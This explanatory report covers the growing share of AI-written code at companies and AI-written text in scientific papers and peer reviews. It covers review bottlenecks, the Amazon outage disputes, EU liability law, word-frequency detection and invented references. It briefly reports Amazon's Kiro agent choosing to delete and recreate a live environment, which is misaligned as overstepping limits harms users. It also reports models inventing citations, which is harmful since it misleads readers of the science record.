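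The reported share of AI-written code also depends on what a company counts. Suppose that in one week agents write 900 lines in three pull requests, and people write 100 lines in seven. AI's share is then 90% of the lines but 30% of the pull requests. If developers replaced a third of the agents' lines before merging, the company could report 90% of lines or 60%, depending on whether it counted first drafts or merged code. Google's 75% and Snap's 65% may therefore measure different things. Google's rise from 25% to 75% is more informative than that comparison, provided the company kept the same method.

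Surveys usually measure whether developers use AI, not how much of their code it writes. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, more than 70% of respondents said they used it every day, but a daily user might have it write one function or an entire program.

The word "approved" is just as vague. Google's figure doesn't distinguish between engineers who read every line and those who only clicked a button.

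### What approval came to mean at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of an unnamed software company where 802 developers opened 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on developers' spending on AI tools.

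By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Active developers averaged 44 pull requests a month, compared with 21 in early 2025. The company also had more developers by then, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, and automatic reviewers made up most of the difference.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
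|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Since the total more than tripled, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. The number on which somebody commented also rose, by about two-thirds. But the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while approving twice as many pull requests without comment.

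The company measured progress by merged pull requests, which reflected the gain in output but not the change in review. Other measures showed little harm. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that their measures miss outages and hard-to-maintain code. Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Reversals per developer grew an estimated 1.4 times.

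Developers at this company produced an estimated 46% more pull requests than colleagues in the same months, at the level of AI use they had reached by April 2026. The company was unusually keen on AI and had many new repositories, and developers chose when to start using AI. In repositories created before 2022, the average gain from adopting AI was about 12%, which could be due to chance.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

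In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied many more companies in less detail. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as commits, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

They used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long legal approval, security checks and trials took, which had little to do with how fast a firm was growing. That is plausible, although a firm that approves new tools quickly may do other things quickly too.

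Coding agents raised the number of lines added by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting whole projects or features, as well as tasks that teams marked as complete once the code was in use. Both counts rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and the results rule out a rise above 12%. The tasks hadn't become larger either, judging by a model that predicted how long each would take an engineer.

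Code review slowed the work after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A larger number of changes would lengthen the queue even if their quality stayed the same, but the extra comments and revisions suggest that each change also needed more attention.

If lines of code really rose by 30% and finished tasks by no more than 12%, firms were adding at least 16% more code for each finished task. Some of that code may have been waiting for review, and developers may have thrown some away, but the rest would be in the product.

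The same narrowing appears among individual developers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI, and compared adopters with similar developers before and after adoption. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with agents that work on their own. At that last stage, the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%.

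Commits per release therefore more than doubled. Some of that increase may come from agents saving their work more often than people do. But the pattern continued beyond GitHub. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

They explain the narrowing by the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at 0 neither can replace the other at all. In a standard economic formula, with that elasticity and equal weight on both kinds of work,

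output = 1 / ∛(½ × 1/*A*³ + ½ × 1/*H*³)

Here *A* is the amount of AI-assisted coding and *H* is the amount of human work, such as choosing what to build and checking it. Both start at 1, which gives an output of 1. If *A* rises to 2.8, as commits did, output rises by only 24%, and unlimited AI coding would raise it by only 26%. But if *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* also rises by 10%, output rises by 36%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why a team in this position gains more from an extra reviewer than from a faster agent.

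The two studies differ on how much more code developers write. Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers never used the tool, which probably explains part of the difference. Both found that much of the increase disappeared before release. The company that He and colleagues studied merged most of its additional pull requests, but did so partly by letting more through without human review.

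### The dispute over Amazon's outages

A company that loosens its checks may not discover the harm until something breaks, and even then people may disagree about the cause. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't pay, see prices or check their accounts. Amazon attributed the failure to a faulty software release.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for a meeting about Amazon's recent failures. The note referred to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected much of the business, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

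Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and that somebody had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Treadwell had also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop.

Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company said its systems then let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

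Amazon did tighten its rules in some form. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. If those rules applied to every change, whoever wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny making special rules for AI. But that would not explain the sentence about senior engineers in the briefing note.

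An earlier dispute was similar. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud customers in one region lost access for 13 hours to a tool for tracking their costs. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the system's environment. Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting access permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. Afterwards, the company required a colleague's review before anyone got access to live systems.

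Both accounts could be true, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent carried it out. Amazon also said it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company released no data that outsiders could use to check this.

### Outages during a rush to repair

In November 2026 a larger group of failures led many people to suspect AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists them. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. Two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and the next day Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency all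 had systems offline.

The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure. The other companies gave the reporters no further details, so the public record doesn't rule out AI in every case, but it contains no evidence that AI-written code was involved.

AI played an indirect part in at least one outage. In October, it helped find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA.

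Repairs can also break things, and urgent ones get less testing than usual. Suppose 10,000 organisations install the same urgent repair in one week, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important. About ten would have an outage that week. Investigators would find ten different local faults and no connection between the systems, even though a single announcement had led to all of them. The repair could still be worth installing, since leaving a known security hole open may be far more dangerous.

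### Why one change is hard to blame

Engineers can quickly find a bad change if they can reproduce the failure at will. If 4,096 changes separate a working version of a program from a broken one, they test the version in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat, which takes twelve tests. But many outages happen only under the load of real customers, so engineers can't reproduce them this easily.

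The search also finds only the change that set off the failure. Microsoft traced its November outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had started to install in the summer. The defect caused the outage during a server upgrade, so testing versions one by one might well have identified the upgrade, not the fix. The outage that day presumably required both, so it makes little sense to assign 60% of the blame to one and 40% to the other.

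AI's contribution is even harder to trace in Amazon's wiki case. Somebody wrote a page that was probably correct at the time, and nobody updated it. An AI tool turned it into advice, an engineer acted on the advice, and the company's systems failed to contain the result. A search of the code for AI's contribution would find nothing, because the tool contributed a sentence in a conversation. Agents at OpenAI check documents for outdated information, but most companies have nothing similar for their old wikis.

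A fair comparison of the safety of AI-written and human-written changes needs the number of failures per change for each, on similar work, and companies rarely publish these figures. Counting the outages that involve AI isn't enough, because the count also depends on how many changes AI writes. If AI writes 75% of a company's changes, and those changes are as safe as people's, they will cause about 75% of the outages that changes cause. If they are half as likely to cause an outage, they will still cause 60%.

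Surveys by companies that sell testing or monitoring tools are weak evidence of whether AI-written code has caused outages. They typically ask managers, who may be guessing about causes that their own engineers couldn't establish. The companies also benefit from alarming results.

### Who answers for the product

Legal duties in Europe largely do not depend on who wrote the code. Two laws that the EU adopted in October 2024 place duties on the manufacturer, which is roughly whoever sells a product under its own name. Neither makes an exception for parts that an AI system wrote.

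The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. A manufacturer must assess the security risks of the whole product, take due care with third-party components, and handle security flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Under the adopted text, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty starts on 11 September 2026, and most of the others start on 11 December 2027. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

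The act also requires manufacturers to list a product's software components, including at least the ones it uses directly. The list helps a company check whether it uses a library with a known flaw. It wouldn't reveal thirty time-conversion functions that agents wrote inside the company's own code, because those aren't separate components. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business don't count as manufacturers, so a company that builds their code into its product is responsible for it.

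The new Product Liability Directive concerns compensation after harm. It replaces a 1985 law and states that software is a product, including software that people use over the internet. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but they don't have to find the faulty commit. If the technology is so complex that proving either point would be excessively difficult, the court must presume that point when it is likely to be true. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They lose that defence when the defect comes from software updates under their control, so they remain liable for defects that accumulate through those updates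 after the sale.

Neither law would have helped Amazon's customers much in March. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed sale. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security and generally excludes ordinary websites, though it may cover an app and the servers it needs. Outages like Amazon's fall mostly under contracts and separate rules on essential services.

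A manufacturer that has paid compensation again faces the problem of tracing the fault. It can try to recover the money from the supplier of a defective component, but it has to show which component was at fault. If its own AI agents wrote that component, there may be no supplier to pursue, and the manufacturer would probably bear the cost itself unless its contract with the AI developer says otherwise.

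## AI-written text in scientific papers

Readers of a scientific paper usually have only the finished text, which doesn't show who or what wrote each sentence. Programs for detecting AI writing in a single paper are unreliable, and they have wrongly flagged work by people still learning English as AI-written. Researchers can estimate AI's share of the text across thousands of papers much more accurately, because they don't have to decide whether any particular paper contains AI writing.

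### Estimating a share from word counts

Suppose a word appears in 1% of the texts people write and 11% of the texts AI writes, and a new batch of texts contains it 3% of the time. If *s* is the share of AI texts in the batch, the observed frequency is a blend of the other two:

observed = (1 − *s*) × human + *s* × AI

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (observed − human) / (AI − human) = (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 20%

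The same word would be almost useless for judging whether AI wrote a particular text. In this example, 89% of the AI texts don't contain it, and people wrote more than a quarter of the texts that do.

In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to the whole vocabulary of 1.1 million papers, sentence by sentence. They took the human frequencies from papers written before ChatGPT. For the AI frequencies, they had a model reduce paragraphs from such papers to outlines and write new paragraphs from them, so that the two sets of texts had nearly the same content but different wording. In tests on mixtures with known AI shares of up to 25%, the method's estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points.

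The table gives their estimates of the share of sentences in abstracts that AI had substantially changed or written.

| Abstracts from | November 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science preprints | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering preprints | 2.9% | 18.0% |
| Nature and related journals | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Mathematics preprints | 2.5% | 7.7% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the first column consists mostly of false positives, and the true shares in the second column are probably a few percentage points lower than shown.

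The AI frequency is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody knows which models scientists use or what they ask for. If scientists' real AI texts contained the word 6% of the time instead of 11%, the same observation would imply a share of 40%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives a real example, in which two research groups studied computer science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated shares of 18% and 35%.

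### Words that suddenly became common

Another method does not use the AI frequency. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and compares how often words appeared with how often they would have been expected to appear, based on earlier years. Statisticians used the same approach to estimate the Covid pandemic's death toll.

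The study extended each word's 2021–2022 trend to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual frequency. In an earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected. New vocabulary also spread quickly during the pandemic, but it consisted of subject words such as "respiratory". The new words of 2024 were almost all style words, and two-thirds of them were verbs.

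If 4.5% of abstracts contain "potential" only because of AI, then AI worked on at least 4.5% of abstracts. The true share is higher because many AI-edited abstracts don't contain the word, and others would have contained it anyway. In the first example, the excess is 3% − 1% = 2%, although AI wrote 20% of the texts. Counting abstracts that contain any of several words brings the estimate closer to the true share, and using ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", raised it to 11%. The published study concludes that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers.

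### Newer estimates

Holzwarth and colleagues, who include two authors of the earlier study, found a way to tighten the bound. The AI frequency of a word can't exceed 100%, so

*s* ≥ (observed − human) / (100% − human)

In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The excess of 17 points shows that AI had worked on at least 17% of abstracts. Dividing that excess by the 67% of abstracts not expected to contain the word raises the minimum to 25%. The researchers then looked for sets of words so broad that nearly every AI-edited text should contain at least one of them, which brings the minimum close to the true share. In simulations, the estimate came within two points of the correct answer.

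They applied the method to almost 1.2 million biomedical papers.

| Share with signs of AI writing or editing | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Random 255-word passages from full papers | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

A paper counts towards the 89% if any of its main text shows signs of AI use, even a single paragraph. The last row therefore better shows how much of the text AI has affected. The share was highest among passages from discussion sections (68%) and lowest among those from methods sections (32%).

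These estimates depend on a forecast of how people would have written without AI, and that forecast becomes less certain every year. Scientists who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its vocabulary, while others deliberately avoid words like "delve". Suppose 97% of papers contain one of the chosen words and the forecast for human papers is 70%. The estimated AI share is then 90%. If human habits had moved to 80%, the correct share would be 85%, and if they had moved to 90%, it would be 70%. Imitation would have to be very common to explain most of the rise. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of the researchers who responded used AI to help with writing, which also makes the high estimates more believable.

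Estimates for other fields are lower, partly because some count sentences rather than papers. If AI had rewritten a fifth of the sentences in every paper, counting sentences would give 20% and counting papers would give 100%. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied the method of Liang and colleagues to computer science papers from 2025 and estimated 28.2% for review papers, which summarise a field, and 18.9% for the rest. A program that classifies individual papers gave 43.3% and 23.3%. Both methods gave higher estimates for reviews, which many people read instead of the original research. In civil engineering, estimates for abstracts from 2025 range from 12.9% in geotechnical journals to 34.6% in construction journals, according to *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026).

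### What authors disclose

Few authors disclose using AI to write. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed it, or about one in 40 of the papers they suspected of containing AI text, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). About 70% of the journals had clear rules on this. The rules also seem to have little effect on how much authors use AI, since the same researchers found similar proportions of suspected AI text in journals with and without a policy, The Scientist reports.

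Disclosure of AI use has risen quickly in mathematics, where it often concerns the research itself. The research group Epoch AI reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Abrishami, 2026). In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), the mathematician Hendrik De Bie checked all 152 preprints that appeared in two branches of mathematics during one week of September and emailed their authors. Statements in 34.9% of the preprints disclosed AI use for the mathematics, and statements in another 5.3% disclosed it only for such things as language or figures. The two groups total about 40%, compared with Epoch AI's 25% for August, though two branches may not be typical of all mathematics.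 Another 3.9% had a statement that no AI was used. The remaining 55.9% had no statement, and several of their authors promised to add one after De Bie's email.

The rise in disclosure may therefore reflect both growing use and a growing willingness to admit it. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* describes colleagues in mathematics who use AI every day and recommend it to others, but still hesitate to mention it in a paper because they fear that readers will judge them for it.

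### More papers, and polish that means less

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how scientists' output changes when they start using AI. They examined 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 and counted a scientist as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract had the statistical marks of AI-written text. They compared each adopter's output before and after that date with that of similar scientists who had not adopted AI.

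Adopters posted 36% more preprints on arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences). But someone who posts many papers during a busy period also has more chances to post one that the detector flags, so the rise in output may partly explain the apparent date of adoption. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

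The number of papers per author can also rise when the total number of papers doesn't. If ten scientists who each wrote one paper alone had instead written the same ten papers in pairs, each would have two papers to their name. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that papers per author on arXiv had risen since ChatGPT's release, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

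Kusumegi and colleagues also studied what readers can infer about a paper's quality from its writing. They measured the complexity of the prose by the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a journal or at a conference as a rough sign of quality. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

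Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, and many good preprints from early 2024 would still have been under review that June. But the pattern makes sense, because careful prose used to take effort, and authors who made that effort were often careful in their research too. Suppose half of all papers are strong, and that 80% of the strong ones and 40% of the weak ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a two in three chance of being strong. If AI makes every paper well written, that chance falls to one in two, and editors can no longer use the prose to help judge whether a paper is strong.

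Each author still benefits from having AI improve a manuscript, but good writing becomes a less reliable guide for everyone who used it to decide quickly what was worth reading. No referee can detect this loss in any one paper. Kusumegi and colleagues expect some editors to rely more on authors' reputations and universities, which would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

### Whether papers are becoming more alike

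Several studies have found that scientific prose is becoming more uniform. Liang and colleagues measured how closely each computer science abstract resembled the abstract most similar to it. By September 2024, AI had changed an estimated 23.0% of sentences in the half of abstracts with the closest matches and 18.7% in the other half. Scientists in crowded fields may use AI more, but a further comparison suggests that AI itself contributed to the similarity. Papers with high and low AI use were about equally close to work from 2022, and a clearer gap appeared only in the comparison with other papers from 2023.

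*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compared papers in the same journal and year and found that AI-assisted papers from outside the U.S. were moving closer to American style. The change was small because the papers were already very similar. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites an analysis of 17 million papers, which found that writing in computer science and engineering has become more exaggerated since 2023. Papers may also be converging in length. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) found this in the journal PLOS ONE after 2022, but cautions that the timing alone doesn't prove AI was the cause.

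*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who received ideas from a model wrote better stories, but the stories were more similar to one another. It also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the wording more uniform and left the main content unchanged. If that holds for science, readers lose some individuality of style but can still learn the same things.

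A narrower choice of topics would be more serious. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues conclude that AI increases individual scientists' influence while narrowing what science as a whole studies. They examine AI as a research tool, not only its use in writing. A tool that finds patterns in data may attract scientists to questions that already have plenty of data, even if they write every word of their papers themselves.

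Kusumegi and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came from Google. The papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited than before. Scientists who adopted AI for writing also cited more books, and the works they cited were about four months newer on average.

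But each scientist can read more widely while the group covers less. Suppose ten scientists each cite five works that nobody else cites, 50 in all. If an AI system then recommends the same ten works to everyone and they cite only those, each scientist cites twice as many works as before, but the group cites only ten. The four references that a model suggested for the biologist's paragraph on an enzyme could narrow the group's coverage in the same way, even if all four were new to the biologist.

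### References to papers that do not exist

Models sometimes suggest papers that do not exist. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, they invented from 20% to 91% of the references they supplied. Authors catch many of these before publication. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to measure how many get through.

The researchers searched for the title of each reference in large databases of publications and then in Google Scholar. Even before ChatGPT, they could not trace a small share of references because of misprints or obscure sources. That share was stable until late 2022, so they treated any later rise above it as the work of AI. Like the excess vocabulary, the rise shows how many references are invented without proving that any particular one is.

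| Collection | Estimated share of references that AI invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% |
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers, mostly from journals) | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% |

The shares are small, but the four collections together would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025 if the trend lasted until December. Most were in papers whose other references were largely real. On arXiv, the proportion of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. Rejecting the worst papers would remove few of the invented references because they are spread thinly over many papers, unlike the serious flaws in AI commits, which were concentrated in about one commit in 180.

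Existing checks stop only a minority of invented references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, but an estimated 79% of all invented references still got through. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into journals, and 85% of those references remained after peer review and editing. Rates of invented references were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth. Among the rest, they did not vary consistently with a journal's influence.

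Later papers may be copying some of the invented references. Google Scholar creates entries for cited works even when it has never found the works themselves, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for works that seem not to exist. A scientist who looks up a doubtful reference may find such an entry and take it as confirmation that the work exists. The same invented title may also appear in two papers without copying, because two authors who ask the same model similar questions may both receive it.

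The study probably misses the invented references that have spread furthest. It counted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers consistently citing the same title, so an invented paper that enough people cited would pass.

Invented references also distribute credit unevenly. When they named real scientists, those scientists had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cited slightly less prominent work. The two results cover different periods and groups. Kusumegi's data ended in June 2024 and included everyone who seemed to use AI for writing. Zhao's data continued for another year, and the comparison of genuine references covered only authors who had let at least one untraceable reference through.

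Authors now have more reason to check AI output before submitting it. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv can suspend people for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Publishers could also use software to look up every cited title. Neither measure addresses citations of real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues think this problem is more common, and finding it requires someone or something to read both papers.

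### Fairer chances and the problem of counting edits

AI removes a disadvantage for many scientists that is unrelated to their research. Most leading journals publish in English, and an author who learned it as an adult may need weeks to write what a native speaker writes in days. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that output rose by 43% to 89%, depending on the collection, among AI adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% among adopters with European names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the difference is consistent with writing having held people back.

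Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 37% of 2025 biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from other countries. The figure was 28% for the United Kingdom and 85% for South Korea. Before 2023, papers from countries where English is not the main language used far fewer of the marker words, many of which are uncommon. By 2025 the two groups used them almost equally often. This convergence reduces variety, but it also suggests that scientists in countries such as South Korea can now write in the style that journals have long rewarded.

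The benefit is only partial, because some referees have begun to take words like "delve" as a sign that an author isn't a native speaker, according to research that Liang and colleagues cite. British authors may also use AI more than estimated, if they are better at noticing and deleting the words that AI overuses.

These uses make the estimates harder to interpret, because papers with very different human contributions may count equally towards the 89%. A chemist who writes a full draft in Korean and has AI translate it has contributed every idea in the paper, while another who types a title and accepts whatever the model produces has contributed almost none, yet both papers may contain the same marker words. The Peking University researchers acknowledge that their method has trouble separating polished text from generated text.

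Liang and colleagues partly answered the objection by having a model proofread 1,000 abstracts from each of several fields. This raised their estimates by only about one percentage point, so correcting spelling and grammar explains little of the 22.5% in computer science. The test does not rule out translation or thorough rewriting, which both replace most of the author's words. None of the word-count methods can show whether the ideas came from a person.

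### Evidence about knowledge

Evidence that AI has changed what scientists know, and not only how they write, is much more limited. Brand looked for it in preprints and found no sign that papers contained more results, based on counts of figures, tables and formal results such as theorems. Errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022 either. The number of papers had grown fastest in artificial intelligence, where many more now mentioned language models. Brand suggests that AI's main effect on open academic research so far may have been more research about language models.

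Counting tables is a rough measure of progress, since one good theorem can matter more than ten tables. Brand also published the analysis in June 2026, when AI's role in mathematics was growing quickly. Disclosures rose more than sixfold between April and August, so a similar analysis of autumn papers could produce a different result.

Word counts would not help much with that analysis. One mathematician told De Bie that AI had found a connection they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. An author could write up such a discovery without using AI, and the text would then show AI's part in it only if the author mentioned it.

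## AI-written text in peer reviews

Scientists also use AI to review one another's papers. The best evidence comes from machine learning, where the leading conferences select full papers, as journals do in other fields, and some publish the reviews.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers for its 2026 meeting, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* by Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026). About four reviewers scored and commented on each paper. An area chair then weighed the reviews and the authors' replies before recommending a decision, and more senior organisers helped with borderline papers. The conference accepted 26.6% of submissions.

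A typical reviewer read about five of these papers, and an area chair handled about 14. The set of papers the field accepts is a property of the whole system, because it results from some 90,000 separate reviews. That set affects what researchers read and whom universities hire. If many reviews were slightly too generous to the same kind of paper, each review could look reasonable, but the field would still accept a different set of papers.

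### How many reviews contain AI text

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) made the first large-scale estimate, using the word-frequency method that researchers later applied to papers. It estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews written after ChatGPT's release, depending on the conference. Reviews for Nature and its related journals showed no such change.

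In November 2025 the detection company Pangram examined the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which also publishes reviews of rejected papers. Its software sorted each review into one of five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reports that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some use of AI.

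Pangram sells detection software, so the software's error rate needs checking. Pangram ran the same program on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classified none as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited. That is good evidence that the program rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing, but it doesn't test how well the program distinguishes reviews written by AI from reviews only polished by AI.

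Independent detectors disagree about how much peer-review text is AI-written. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, ran two of them, MELD and GigaCheck, on ICLR reviews from several years, setting each to flag one in 1,000 reviews from before 2023.

| ICLR meeting | Reviews flagged by MELD | Reviews flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
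| 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |

Reviewers write in the autumn before each meeting, so the last row describes November 2026. Part of the disagreement comes from polishing. When Gusev had a model polish 2,100 human reviews without changing their points, MELD flagged 39.5% of them and GigaCheck 7.7%. GigaCheck missed about a third of 5,000 reviews written entirely by AI. MELD's figure therefore overestimates how many reviews AI wrote, and GigaCheck's probably underestimates it.

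Reviewers' own reports also suggest that AI use is common. ICML 2026 assigned each reviewer either a conservative policy, which banned AI, or a permissive one, which allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. In a survey afterwards, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used AI. So did 22.5% of those under the ban, even though the survey left out people the organisers had already caught breaking it.

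### Effects on scores and acceptance

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used the detector GPTZero to estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of 28,028 ICLR 2024 reviews with AI help. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

To find out whether this changed decisions, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper that had only human reviews. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 might be matched with one that had human scores of 6, 5 and 7. Among papers with suitable scores, the researchers chose the one whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content. They found matches for 2,580 papers.

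Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6. Conferences have limited room, so accepting one more borderline paper may well mean rejecting another.

Matching makes the papers comparable, but not the reviewers. Reviewers who use AI may be busier or more generous than others, and might have given higher scores even without it. The researchers also couldn't tell whether AI had formed a reviewer's opinion or only corrected the English.

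ICML's two policies allowed a fairer test. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the conservative one. They accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively.

Many reviewers ignored the ban, so the trial compared less AI use with more. In a sample of reviews, Pangram classified 59% of those for the moved papers as human-written, compared with 37% for the others. Given the group sizes, the permissive policy is unlikely to have raised the acceptance rate by more than about two percentage points. This doesn't contradict the ICLR result, because allowing polishing may have little effect on scores even if letting a model make the whole judgment raises them.

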